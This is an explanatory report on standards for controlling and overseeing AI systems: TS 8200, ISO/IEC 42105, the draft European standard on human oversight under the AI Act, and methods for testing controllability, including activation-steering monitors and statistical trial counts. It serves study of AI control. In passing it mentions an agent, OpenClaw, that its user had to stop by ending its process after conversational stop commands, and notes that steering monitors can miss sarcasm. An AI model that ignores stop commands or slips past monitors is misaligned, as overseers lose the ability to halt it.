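UN Regulation No. 157 can set deadlines in seconds because it covers one driving task. Standards bodies, by contrast, are trying to describe control and oversight for AI systems in every sector. ISO and IEC have finished TS 8200, on controllability, and are drafting ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight. European bodies are drafting prEN 18229-3 to support Article 14 of the AI Act.

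### How TS 8200 came about

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 documents and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body.

The ISO/IEC proposal of August 2021 gave six connected reasons for writing TS 8200. The proposal argued that nobody can fully explain what a deep neural network does, so its behaviour is partly uncertain and can endanger users in unpredicted ways. If such a system makes a wrong decision and nobody outside can intervene, the consequences may be bad. Engineers should therefore decide during design the exact points at which someone else can take control. They should keep the costs and added uncertainty of taking control low, and they need agreed methods for testing whether the arrangement works.

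This argument does not require AI to become easier to explain. A nurse who sees that a drug pump's flow is above what the doctor ordered can press "hold" without knowing why the software raised it. Errors are harder to spot when nobody yet knows the correct output, as when software predicts which university applicants will do well.

SC 42 took more than 26 months to reach the draft of October 2023, and then less than six to publish. The proposal was already labelled "TS", so the subcommittee planned a technical specification from the start, rather than settling for this lower-ranking document after failing to agree on an International Standard. A specification also suits a subject on which experts have little shared practice, because they can try out the text first.

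The published document has 34 pages and covers four areas, according to ISO/IEC:

- observing a system's state and moving it to another;
- the process and cost of transferring control;
- reacting to uncertainty during a transfer;
- verification and validation, which means checking that the controls work.

The proposal listed the same four areas in almost the same words. All four concern the system and its connection to a controller. They do not cover whether the controller has enough training, time or authority, which belongs in a document on human oversight.

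### The guidance on human oversight

SC 42 began that document, ISO/IEC 42105, in August 2023. Three catalogue entries titled *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, from DIN (2025), ISS and the standards database Genorma, give its scope and history. The document offers guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, and uses "human oversight" to mean both. According to its scope, it also "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200".

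Under the ISO/IEC definition, control is part of oversight. An appeal against a refused loan, which Manheim and Homewood count as oversight, fits this definition less well because the applicant neither controls nor monitors the system.

The word "extends" is consistent with the claim in TS 8200 that controllability is a prerequisite of human oversight. But SC 42, the subcommittee that wrote that claim, started work on its oversight document almost eight months before it published TS 8200.

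The subcommittee opened a ballot on a committee draft in December 2024 and a twelve-week ballot on the next version, the draft International Standard, on 24 November 2025. DIN accepted comments in Germany until 16 February 2026. At this stage, at least 75% of the national members that vote must approve the text (ISO, 2026). A final draft then needs the same majority in a confirmation vote. In July 2026, Portail Qualité still listed ISO/IEC 42105 as under development. Its scope is public, but the draft costs at least €74.40 in Germany.

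### What the Commission asked for

In May 2023, the European Commission formally asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act, which the EU had not yet adopted. The two private organisations accepted and gave the work to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21.

The European Commission replaced the request two years later to match the final text of the Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, although CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The draft standard on human oversight reached public enquiry eleven months after that deadline.

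The request's only requirement on human oversight is that the specifications "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. It also refers to specific requirements for sector-level specifications on human oversight, but the section it cites contains none. The drafters therefore received no instructions on how oversight of a drug pump should differ from oversight of software that scores university applicants.

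The stricter general conditions require each standard to include, where applicable, testing methods and criteria that others can verify objectively. An annex must show which clauses serve which requirements of the Act and list any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. A standard may define a term differently from the Act as long as it does not contradict the Act, but the legal definition prevails when a company uses the standard to comply.

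CEN and CENELEC may base their standards on ISO or IEC documents only if those documents are compatible with the Act's purpose, definitions and requirements. The role TS 8200 can play in Europe depends on this condition.

### From one draft to three

JTC 21 called its original combined document on logging, transparency and human oversight the "AI trustworthiness framework". One of the contributors wrote in StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) that national experts received a working draft on 12 November 2024 and had until 10 December to comment. (The Serbian catalogue gives 12 November as the end of a comment period, so the two records may describe different rounds.)

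The combined document lasted for more than another year. In December 2025 AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, still referred to it in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025). By March 2026 JTC 21 had begun to divide it, and ISS registered a Part 3 on "Transparency and human oversight". When DIN opened its own project on 29 May, Part 3 covered only human oversight. Logging became Part 1 and transparency Part 2.

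The split allowed JTC 21 to submit the logging draft for enquiry in May, two months before the one on human oversight. It also means a provider has to read two more documents to find out what an overseer can see, because status displays fall under transparency and alarm histories under logging.

### What Part 3 covers

The table of contents of Part 3 is free, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for the clauses. BSI's website also invited people to read the draft and comment on it. The scope includes requirements and guidance, and the draft is "primarily intended" for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which the Act calls providers.

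According to the headings published by DIN, oversight starts with risk management. The provider identifies risk scenarios, considers a "reaction timeframe", and then selects and documents measures. This order makes sense because the time available limits which measures can work. In the earlier drug pump example, an overdose harms the patient after 20 seconds, but an alarm and a nurse need 25 seconds to make the pump safe. A provider who worked out the time first would see that an alarm is not enough. The next heading, on the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, appears to address such cases. Another covers "overload and conflict", which might include one nurse receiving alarms from several pumps at once.

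Part 3 sorts oversight measures into three categories. In a retrospective review, a person examines what the system has done, for example by checking a week of doses in the pump's log. An alert-triggered measure calls a person when something goes wrong. With continuous monitoring, someone watches the system throughout. The drafters treat retrospective review as a substantial category, giving it about two pages and the other two about one page each.

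Other headings concern measures that the provider leaves to the deployer. The clause under one of them, "Limitations on residual risk", may limit how much a provider can leave to the deployer. The wording of Article 14 sets no such limit. For instance, if the pump's maker relied on the hospital to keep a nurse within reach, it might have to show that the remaining risk was small enough.

The draft then lists four functions for the person assigned to oversight: disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition". The first three repeat the verbs of Article 14(4)(d). The fourth corresponds to the stop function in point (e), but its heading mentions only the safe state, not a halt. If the clause follows its heading, a pump could comply by switching to a low fixed flow, and its maker would not have to argue that this counts as a halt.

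The draft has a clause for remote biometric identification on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Judging by the heading, the product itself would have to hold back a match that nobody has reviewed, so compliance with the two-person rule in Article 14(5) would depend less on staff discipline.

The draft of Part 1, on logging, gives some indication of how demanding the clauses in Part 3 will be, which the headings do not show. The same working group wrote it, and part of its text is public. The draft uses "shall", the word for requirements in standards, and makes providers answer questions about each hazardous situation, including whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm. The rule sets no number of months, because the right number depends on the product. Part 3 may treat the reaction timeframe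 the same way and require the pump's maker to calculate the 20 seconds, rather than setting a figure itself.

Part 1 also defines an event as a change of state, including an expected change that fails to occur. If a pump failed to respond to the "hold" key, that would count as an event, even though the pump's state had not changed. Without this rule, the log might have no entry for the moment when the nurse lost control.

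### How the three documents compare

| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | ISO/IEC 42105 | prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Published in April 2024 | Draft International Standard, still in development in July 2026 | Draft European standard, in public enquiry from July 2026 |
| Intended users | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Any organisation | Mainly providers |
| Whom it binds by itself | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
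| Guidance or requirements | Mainly guidance | Guidance | Both |
| Part of controllability covered | States, transitions, transfer of control and its cost, and testing | How people control and monitor a system, building on TS 8200 | Time to react, and functions to disregard, override, reverse or reach a safe state |
| Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | No | No | Only if the Commission cites the final standard in the Official Journal |

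ISO/IEC 42105 expressly builds on TS 8200, but it is unclear from the headings of Part 3 whether that part does too. "Safe state" and "transition" are central to TS 8200, but "safe state" is also in the Act, and safety engineers had long used both terms. The draft of Part 1 requires a provider to apply with it an international document on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, and two European ones, on quality management and risk management, but not TS 8200. JTC 21 is therefore willing to make an international text compulsory for anyone who follows its standard, but TS 8200 would be an awkward choice because it is mainly guidance.

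### What international standards lack

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains why Europe could not simply adopt international standards. Existing ISO/IEC documents tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, such as its finances or reputation, whereas the Act protects individuals' health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital could manage every risk to itself, for instance by buying insurance, without making its patients any safer.

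The JRC also found that international documents focus on organisations rather than products, and often do not address newer techniques such as generative AI. A text that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because a company cannot show that it has met a recommendation as it can with a requirement. But the JRC also warned that a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive".

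These criticisms do not all apply equally to TS 8200. The criticism about organisations does not apply, because TS 8200 is about the system itself. But its definition of a safe state does not specify whose wishes count, so a provider could apply it with only its own interests in mind. The criticism about guidance is the most serious, and it also rules out ISO/IEC 42105, however good its advice may be.

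For human oversight, the JRC wanted clear requirements on how providers choose, implement and test measures, with results that others can verify. It did not expect a standard to list the right measures for every system. The headings of Part 3 follow this approach closely.

JTC 21 had already decided to work alone on the most important texts. It declined to develop the standards on risk management and trustworthiness with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the September 2024 issue of the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which publishes the newsletter, takes part in the committee's work. Companies that sell worldwide may therefore have to follow one text on human oversight in Europe and another where customers expect the ISO/IEC version.

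### Presumption of conformity in practice

A finished European standard has no special legal effect at first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks whether the standard reflects the Act accurately and, if so, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only after that citation. An inspector can still challenge the pump but has to show what is wrong with it, and the maker does not have to prove from scratch that its oversight is "effective".

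The first standard written for the EU AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard covers how a provider organises its work but does not address whether anyone can stop the product.

Part 3 would likewise cover only human oversight. The pump's maker would need other standards for risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, and some of these depend on one another. In July 2026 JTC 21 had 35 documents in development, including the risk management document that Part 1 refers to. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a guide that JTC 21 is also preparing, which explains how the standards fit together. Following the guide will not give a presumption of conformity.

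Companies usually follow the standards because other methods cost more and are administratively harder, according to *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025). Berendt and colleagues also point out that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as "part of EU law". It therefore matters who writes them and who can read them.

Until the standards are ready, companies can use advice from national authorities. AESIA issued its guideline on human oversight for this purpose and intends to update it as the standards develop. Following such advice can help a provider prepare, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

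### Who writes the standards

Large companies have more influence in JTC 21 than other participants. Gornet interviewed experts on the committee for a doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). Those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and members of civil society groups struggled to find the time and money to take part. A team can follow several drafts at once and send somebody to every meeting, which a lone volunteer can't do.

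Berendt and colleagues add that civil society organisations often have only observer status, and that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard. The Act requires participants only to "seek" a balanced representation of interests, not to achieve it. The main remedy they propose is compulsory independent audits. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a company that tests and certifies products and would probably gain from such a rule. This is a reason to examine the remedy separately from the argument about representation, which rests on other evidence.

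The Commission and the committee have answered these criticisms in part. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC must report how they involved small companies and societal groups. JTC 21 surveyed its own participants in spring 2025 and received 146 responses from 195 eligible people, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The survey can show who sits on the committee but not whose wording ends up in the standards. The Commission also reviews every finished standard before citing it, but by then the choices have been made. Its review is more likely to catch a clause that contradicts Article 14 than a reaction time that is lawful but convenient for manufacturers.

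### Who can read them

Harmonised standards are usually behind a paywall. A patient who wanted to know how quickly a drug pump must reach a safe state would have to buy the standard, even though the pump's legal status may depend on it.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, and the Commission acknowledges in its request that the public may ask for access to those written for the AI Act. Some drafts are already open, including the quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), which the Greek standards body put online. The ruling weakens the criticism for finished European standards but does not cover TS 8200 or ISO/IEC 42105, since neither is harmonised.

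### Will the text be precise enough?

Gornet also found in the interviews that the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver on time. Standards bodies wrote in general terms to avoid hard choices about values. Gornet concluded that the trustworthiness framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. For example, a clause that told the pump's maker to provide "effective oversight" would add nothing to Article 14.

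Gornet updated the thesis in March 2025, when the framework was still a single document. Part 3 now has clauses on subjects that Article 14 does not mention, such as the reaction timeframe and overload. Another clause concerns testing for automation bias, whereas the Act only requires the overseer to be aware of it. The drafters have therefore at least identified some of the practical questions, though they may have answered them vaguely.

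The thesis proposes standards for specific uses instead of one standard for all systems. This would suit the pump, because engineers and nurses could agree on times and safe states for a known class of device. But the committee, which is already late, would have to write many more documents. The Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors, so JTC 21 could finish the general text first and then add sector specifications where they are most needed.

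### Delay and the attempt to catch up

According to the catalogue entry for Part 1, its enquiry was due in February 2025 but started in May 2026, more than 15 months late. The JRC attributed earlier delays to disagreements over which new documents to write and what they should cover. Part of the delay comes from trying to include many interests, since a committee of a few large companies would probably have agreed sooner.

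On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC put new projects on hold unless they served the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It also allowed the requested standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November, the Commission again pressed for the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

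Critics may object that skipping a vote removes a safeguard. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC say that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders and that the measure is exceptional and temporary. But if they skip the vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If a hospital pointed out in September 2026 that the clause on alarms fails to cover night shifts, the first edition could still contain the mistake, and a pump maker that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

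The quality management standard took about nine months from its published draft to adoption, and the catalogue expects Part 1 to take a year. At those rates, Part 3 would be ready between late April and early August 2027. The Commission would then have four to seven months to review and cite it before the first duties of human oversight apply in December 2027. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before Part 3 would be ready, so the Commission may have to extend it again.

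## How can controllability be measured and tested?

The European Commission wants AI standards to include tests whose results others can verify. Engineers have had an exact test of controllability for simple machines since around 1960, when Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept into control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. But the test requires equations describing the system in a form that nobody has for a large AI model.

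### The exact test

Let x(k) be a list of numbers that describes a system at step k, and let u(k) be the controller's input at that step. In a linear system, the next state is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, and B describes what the input does to it. If the system starts at zero, its state is B u(0) after one step and AB u(0) + B u(1) after two. Whatever the controller does, the state after two steps is a combination of the columns of B and AB. For a state with n numbers, the controller can reach every state if the matrix

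[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, which means that n of its columns point in independent directions. Waiting longer than n steps adds no new directions.

If a system is described by two numbers and A = diag(1, 2), the first number stays the same without input and the second doubles at every step. If B = (1, 0), the input affects only the first number. AB is also (1, 0), so the matrix [B AB] has rank 1 instead of 2 and the system fails the test. If the second number starts at 1, it will be 1,024 after ten steps whatever the controller does.

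If B = (1, 1), the input affects both numbers equally. AB is (1, 2), so the rank is 2 and the controller can reach any state. For example, an input of −4 followed by 4 takes the system from (0, 1) to (−4, −2) and then to (0, 0). A single input is enough because the two numbers develop at different rates. If both doubled, AB would be (2, 2), and the rank would fall back to 1.

The test doesn't measure how strong the input has to be. Suppose the controller in the second example can only choose inputs between −1 and 1. Once the second number reaches 1.1, it doubles to 2.2, and the strongest correction brings it down only to 1.2. It then grows without limit, even though the system passes the test. A real controller therefore also has to act early enough, as with the nurse and the drug pump.

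Observability has a matching test. If the controller has only a measurement y(k) = C x(k), it can work out the whole state from successive measurements when the rows C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ together have rank n. With C = (1, 0), it measures only the first number and cannot detect that the second is doubling. With C = (1, 1), it measures the sum of the two, and the rank is 2. If the sum goes from 5 to 8 in one step without any input, the second number must have started at 3 and the first at 2.

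A system can pass the test for controllability and fail the one for observability. With B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 0), some sequence of inputs would bring the system to zero, but the controller can't determine which one. TS 8200 similarly requires a system both to show its states and to carry out instructions.

### Why the test does not carry over to AI models

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) explains why this kind of analysis is largely infeasible for generative models, such as those that write text or control robots. These models have billions or trillions of parameters and are strongly nonlinear, so the effect of an input depends on the model's current state, and no single pair of matrices A and B can describe this dependence.

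The state is also partly hidden. A developer can read every number inside its own model without knowing what most of them mean, and a customer usually sees only the output. When a model acts on websites or talks to people, their responses affect what happens next, and the controller has no equations to predict those responses.

Finally, a result for one version of a model may not hold after retraining, which changes the model's parameters. Even with fixed parameters, what counts as safe behaviour depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that developers cannot list all of these in advance.

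Their alternative is to correct the model while it runs. Engineers never fully described a jet engine in equations either. They measured a few important quantities and corrected them through feedback. Amo Alonso and Pavone divide a generative model into four nested processes where a controller might do the same:

- combining information from different tokens (words or parts of words);
- passing the result through a stack of layers;
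- repeating this until the output is complete;
- exchanging outputs with a user or the outside world.

One of their examples works between the layers. A "sensor" reads a feature, such as how negative a text is, from the model's internal numbers h, using weights W that engineers have fitted to labelled examples. If the reading is above a limit, an "actuator" makes the smallest change to h that brings it back:

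change = (limit − reading) × W / ‖W‖²

Suppose h = (2, 1), W = (3, 4) and the limit is 5. The reading is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖W‖² is 25, so the controller adds (−0.6, −0.8) to h. The new h is (1.4, 0.2), which gives a reading of exactly 5. If the original reading had been within the limit, the controller would have left h unchanged.

In experiments that Amo Alonso and Pavone summarise, this method made text from the language model Llama-3-8B less negative and kept it as natural as before. It also slowed a simulated robot without lowering its success rate. Neither model needed retraining.

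The method guarantees only the sensor's reading, though, not the model's behaviour, so if the sensor mistakes sarcasm for praise, the controller will leave a hostile text unchanged. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital or university that rents a model over the internet does not normally have. Amo Alonso and Pavone call their framework far from finished, and note that engineers have so far designed each controller without regard to the other three levels.

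### Estimating what a controller can reach

Someone without access to a model's internals can try many inputs and record the outputs. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test with a known margin of error. They call an output reachable if some sequence of inputs produces it from a given starting prompt. The model is controllable over a set of outputs if users can reach all of them from every starting prompt.

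The tester divides the possible outputs into N groups and decides to ignore any group that turns up with a probability below p. To find all the other groups with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the tester needs m samples, where

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

For example, a tester might divide a score for the formality of a text into 10 bands, ignore bands with a probability below 1%, and require 95% confidence. This takes 528 conversations from one starting prompt. Because a single awkward prompt could make every output look uncontrollable, Cheng and colleagues also use a weaker standard that allows a small share of prompts to fail. If that share is 10%, and the tester accepts overestimating the controllable range by up to 5%, the test needs 57 starting prompts. The total is about 30,000 conversations, which is feasible for software but not for a test with nurses.

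The results were worse than many users might expect. In one test, users asked Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, for a certain level of formality and corrected its responses over five turns. Without worked examples in the prompt, the formality levels they could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half of the scale. Results varied widely between models and tasks, so Cheng and colleagues recommend analysing each case separately. Gemma3-4B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and little can be inferred about them from its score, but the same test would work on them.

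Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such results as certificates. A benchmark measures typical behaviour on fixed questions, which developers can train for, whereas a certificate comes with a confidence level and the conditions under which it may fail. They add that a certificate holds "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The formula works for any way of choosing prompts, but the result still depends on the prompts that the tester chose. For example, an attacker who searches for the right words may easily produce an output that appears in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

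Being able to steer a model's style is also different from being able to stop it. A model that cannot write informally may still halt at once when someone ends its process. Amo Alonso and Pavone regard intervention through conversation as the last line of defence, because the model has already finished its output by the time anyone can respond. Summer Yue intervened through conversation when she sent stop commands to OpenClaw from her phone. Ending the program on its host computer, by contrast, did not depend on how the model interpreted a message.

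### What TS 8200 provides

TS 8200 takes a more traditional approach, in which developers verify and validate the transitions to the target states. Verification means checking a product against its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in practice. If the specification for a drug pump requires the "hold" key to stop the flow within 3 seconds, a laboratory can verify this with a stopwatch. Validation might show that nurses wearing gloves cannot feel whether they have pressed the key.

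Dividing operation into states makes the verification finite. The pump in the earlier example had five states. ISO/IEC also count a return to the same state as a transition, so there are at most 5 × 5 = 25 transitions. Adding a sixth state for gross overdoses raises the number to 36. Some of these transitions should be impossible, and a tester would confirm, for instance, that the pump never goes from "off" straight to "infusing above the limit".

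This works less well for the learned part of a system, which can always have states that nobody has identified, so a tester can cover all 25 transitions and still miss a state.

The testing clause of TS 8200 covers functional and non-functional tests. A functional test of the pump would check whether "hold" stops the flow. Non-functional tests usually cover qualities such as speed, reliability and security. One such test might check whether "hold" still works when the processor is overloaded. Two annexes give examples of how to document the results of verification and validation, which could help an inspector who did not see the tests.

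The clause also includes "retrospective validation", which in the pharmaceutical industry means validating a process already in use from its past records. A hospital could do something similar by comparing every press of "hold" in a year of pump logs with what the flow did next. The logs record real nurses under real conditions, but dangerous faults may be too rare to appear in them. They also cannot show cases where a nurse should have pressed "hold" and did not, unless the pump recorded the fault separately.

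TS 8200 also has a clause on controllability levels, which could help a hospital compare two pumps if each level corresponds to something measurable. ISO 26262, for example, bases its driver controllability classes on the share of people who could avoid harm.

TS 8200 sets separate requirements for systems that keep learning during use. These systems are harder to test because they soon differ from the version that was tested. If a pump's dosing software learns from each patient, trials run in January apply only to the software as it was then. The maker can repeat the tests after every significant change, or keep the stop function outside the part that learns. A mechanical clamp on the tube works the same way whatever the software has learned, so its test results stay valid, unlike results on how quickly the software detects its own errors.

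Developers can also combine different kinds of evidence. ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3, a draft specification on testing AI, covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Formal methods use mathematical proof, which could establish that the pump's ordinary control software does not ignore "hold" in any of its defined states. In a simulation, testers can cause overdoses without endangering a patient. But proofs and simulations rely on a description of the pump that may be inaccurate, so someone also has to press the key on a real one.

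### An illustrative test plan

The following illustrative plan does not come from TS 8200 or any other standard. It uses the version of the drug pump whose cap halves the excess flow, so a fault harms the patient after 40 seconds. The pump takes 3 seconds to reach a safe state, which leaves 37 seconds for all earlier steps.

| What to measure | How to test it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stop commands obeyed | Press "hold" 299 times on several pumps, at different flow rates, with full and low batteries, and with an overloaded processor | No failures |
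| Time to a safe state | Measure the time from each press until the flow stops | 3 seconds or less every time |
| Share of faults noticed | Raise the flow to a training dummy without warning while 60 nurses do their usual work, one fault per nurse | At least 90% press "hold" within 37 seconds |
| Unnecessary stops | Count how often the same nurses press "hold" when nothing is wrong | A limit based on how long patients can go without the drug |

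The last row is necessary because a nurse could catch every fault by pressing "hold" every few seconds. The plan also measures the pump separately from the nurses. If the pump carries out every command but only half the nurses notice the fault, the maker needs to improve the alarm rather than the motor's speed, or the hospital needs more staff.

### How many trials are enough?

The 299 trials here, like the 299 test drivers in the car maker's case, come from a short calculation. If a stop function fails with probability p each time, the probability that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials to make a perfect run unlikely if the claim is false:

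(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 trials. The formula from Cheng and colleagues uses the same arithmetic, but here there is only one group of outputs to find. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is about 3 divided by the failure rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
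|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Ten successful demonstrations of a stop button are weak evidence that it is reliable, because a button that fails one time in ten would still work in all ten demonstrations about 35% of the time.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often people use the control. If the nurses in a large hospital press "hold" 10,000 times a year, that rate means 100 failures. A robot can press a key 30,000 times to support a claim of a lower failure rate, but no hospital can run that many trials with nurses.

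The testers must also fix the number of trials in advance. If one trial fails, they cannot start again and report only the next run without failures. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim of less than 1%. Repairing the pump after a failure is a good idea, but the repaired pump is a new version and needs its own 299 trials.

If the slowest stop in the same 299 trials took 2.8 seconds, the tester can also claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of stops take no longer than that.

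These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Pressing the key 299 times on one pump in one afternoon gives little evidence about other pumps or other days. Software makes this worse because a program often responds identically to identical conditions. If "hold" fails only during a network update, 299 presses without an update will not reveal the fault. The tester has to vary the conditions, and the results apply only to the range of conditions tested.

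Tests with people leave more uncertainty because they are smaller. If 54 of the 60 nurses notice the fault in time, the observed share of 90% meets the pass mark. But the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that at least about 81% of similar nurses would notice it in time. To show that the true share is at least 90%, it would need a better result or more nurses.

### Checklists or experiments?

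An authority enforcing Article 14 of the AI Act has to decide how much of this evidence to demand. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe options ranging from checklists to experiments. They present arguments but no experiment of their own.

A checklist turns the law into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. Checklists are inexpensive, familiar from other audits, and able to catch obvious gaps. For example, an auditor who asked about a stop button would have found that the Waymo support agent did not have one.

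But a checklist can show that a measure exists without showing that it works. A hospital can truthfully report that it has told its nurses about automation bias, but this does not prove that they now question the pump's readings. The list also has no natural end. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could add ever more detailed items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

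*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into numbered questions for companies that use language models in hiring, but the questions are uneven in quality. One is whether overseers are "adequately trained", and most companies will answer yes. Another is which anomalies the company must report to the overseers, which it can answer only if it has decided what counts as an anomaly. The second kind of question is harder to satisfy with a formality and takes no more effort to ask.

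An experiment would produce direct evidence of whether oversight is effective. Real overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected errors, intervened when necessary and correctly overrode bad outputs. Researchers could also compare several designs, such as different ways of explaining the system's output, and choose the one that works best.

Experiments are expensive, however, and need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. Results from one setting may not apply in another. For example, nurses in a quiet intensive care unit may notice a fault that nurses on a crowded ward would miss. Langer and colleagues add that reliable conclusions often require several studies, which small companies can rarely afford.

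Some requirements also have no correct answer to test against. In the pump trial, the researchers know the flow is too high because they raised it. With software that scores university applicants, researchers could swap two applicants' grades and see whether the admissions officer notices. But they cannot easily plant an "unfair" score, because fairness has several definitions and no system can satisfy all of them at once. Baum and Laux see a similar difficulty in setting a threshold for effective oversight without a "ground truth" for what is safe enough.

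*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a general way to measure oversight, by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm from the human intervention itself. This suits the pump because it counts both the overdoses that nurses prevent and the treatments they interrupt unnecessarily. But measuring the reduction requires comparing the same system with and without oversight. A hospital can do that on training dummies, but not on patients. A university would first have to agree on what counts as harm to an applicant.

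Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards as the best available. Setting pass marks before the test prevents this. The company has to commit to a pass mark and explain it, but the authority does not need to know the ideal value.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. Controllability and oversight could also be tested separately. The provider can test the pump's stop function thousands of times in a laboratory at little cost, and the results apply to every hospital that uses the pump under the tested conditions. Experiments with people can then focus on whether overseers notice faults and respond in time, which differs between hospitals.

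Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests, and the same division helps here. After a software update, the provider should test the stop function again. If the hospital halves its night staff, the trial with the nurses is out of date even though the pump has not changed. An update that changes the alarm or the display makes both sets of results out of date.

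## Does a controllable system make human oversight effective?

Controllability alone does not make oversight effective. A drug pump can respond to all 299 presses of its "hold" key in a laboratory and still harm a patient on the ward. The nurse may be exhausted, misread the screen or fear a reprimand for interrupting the treatment, and improving the key would not solve these problems.

### What else an overseer needs

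*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It considers an overseer effective only if four conditions hold. The table applies them to the nurse and the pump.

| Condition | Meaning | How the nurse could fall short | Does a controllable pump provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The overseer can change the system or its effects | The hospital does not let this nurse stop the pump | Partly; permission has to come from the hospital |
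| Epistemic access | The overseer knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | The nurse does not know which dose the doctor ordered | Partly; the pump shows its state but not what the patient needs |
| Self-control | The overseer can choose an action and carry it through | The nurse is too tired to pay attention | No |
| Fitting intentions | The overseer wants to reduce risk and gives other interests their proper weight | The nurse cares more about avoiding paperwork | No |

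How fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the system. Sterz and colleagues leave open how effective oversight must be in a given case, so a regulator cannot derive a minimum standard directly from their conditions.

They also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. By this test, the Waymo support agent was not responsible for failing to stop the circling car, because she had no command that would stop it. Appointing an overseer without giving them power provides a company with someone to blame but does not reduce the risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations.

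That paper also breaks the conditions down into more practical ones. To intervene, overseers need authority, the relevant skills, willingness to act and a correct understanding of the situation. If several people share the task, they also have to coordinate. The intervention also has to be feasible at that moment. A nurse may meet every other condition and still be unable to use "hold" because this patient cannot go without the drug.

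An overseer's willingness to intervene depends partly on the employer. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report each time they override the system, they may let doubtful outputs pass. Conflicting roles can also discourage intervention. A personnel manager whose job is to invite the best candidates may hesitate to correct an unfair ranking if that means inviting people who look less suitable on paper.

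Adding a second overseer does not always help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* applies its framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers and finds a risk of diffuse responsibility, with neither person clearly in charge.

People who rely on AI also get less practice at the task themselves, and may lose the expertise they need to notice its mistakes. They would then be worse at judging when to stop the system, even though the stop function would still pass its laboratory tests.

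### Automation bias

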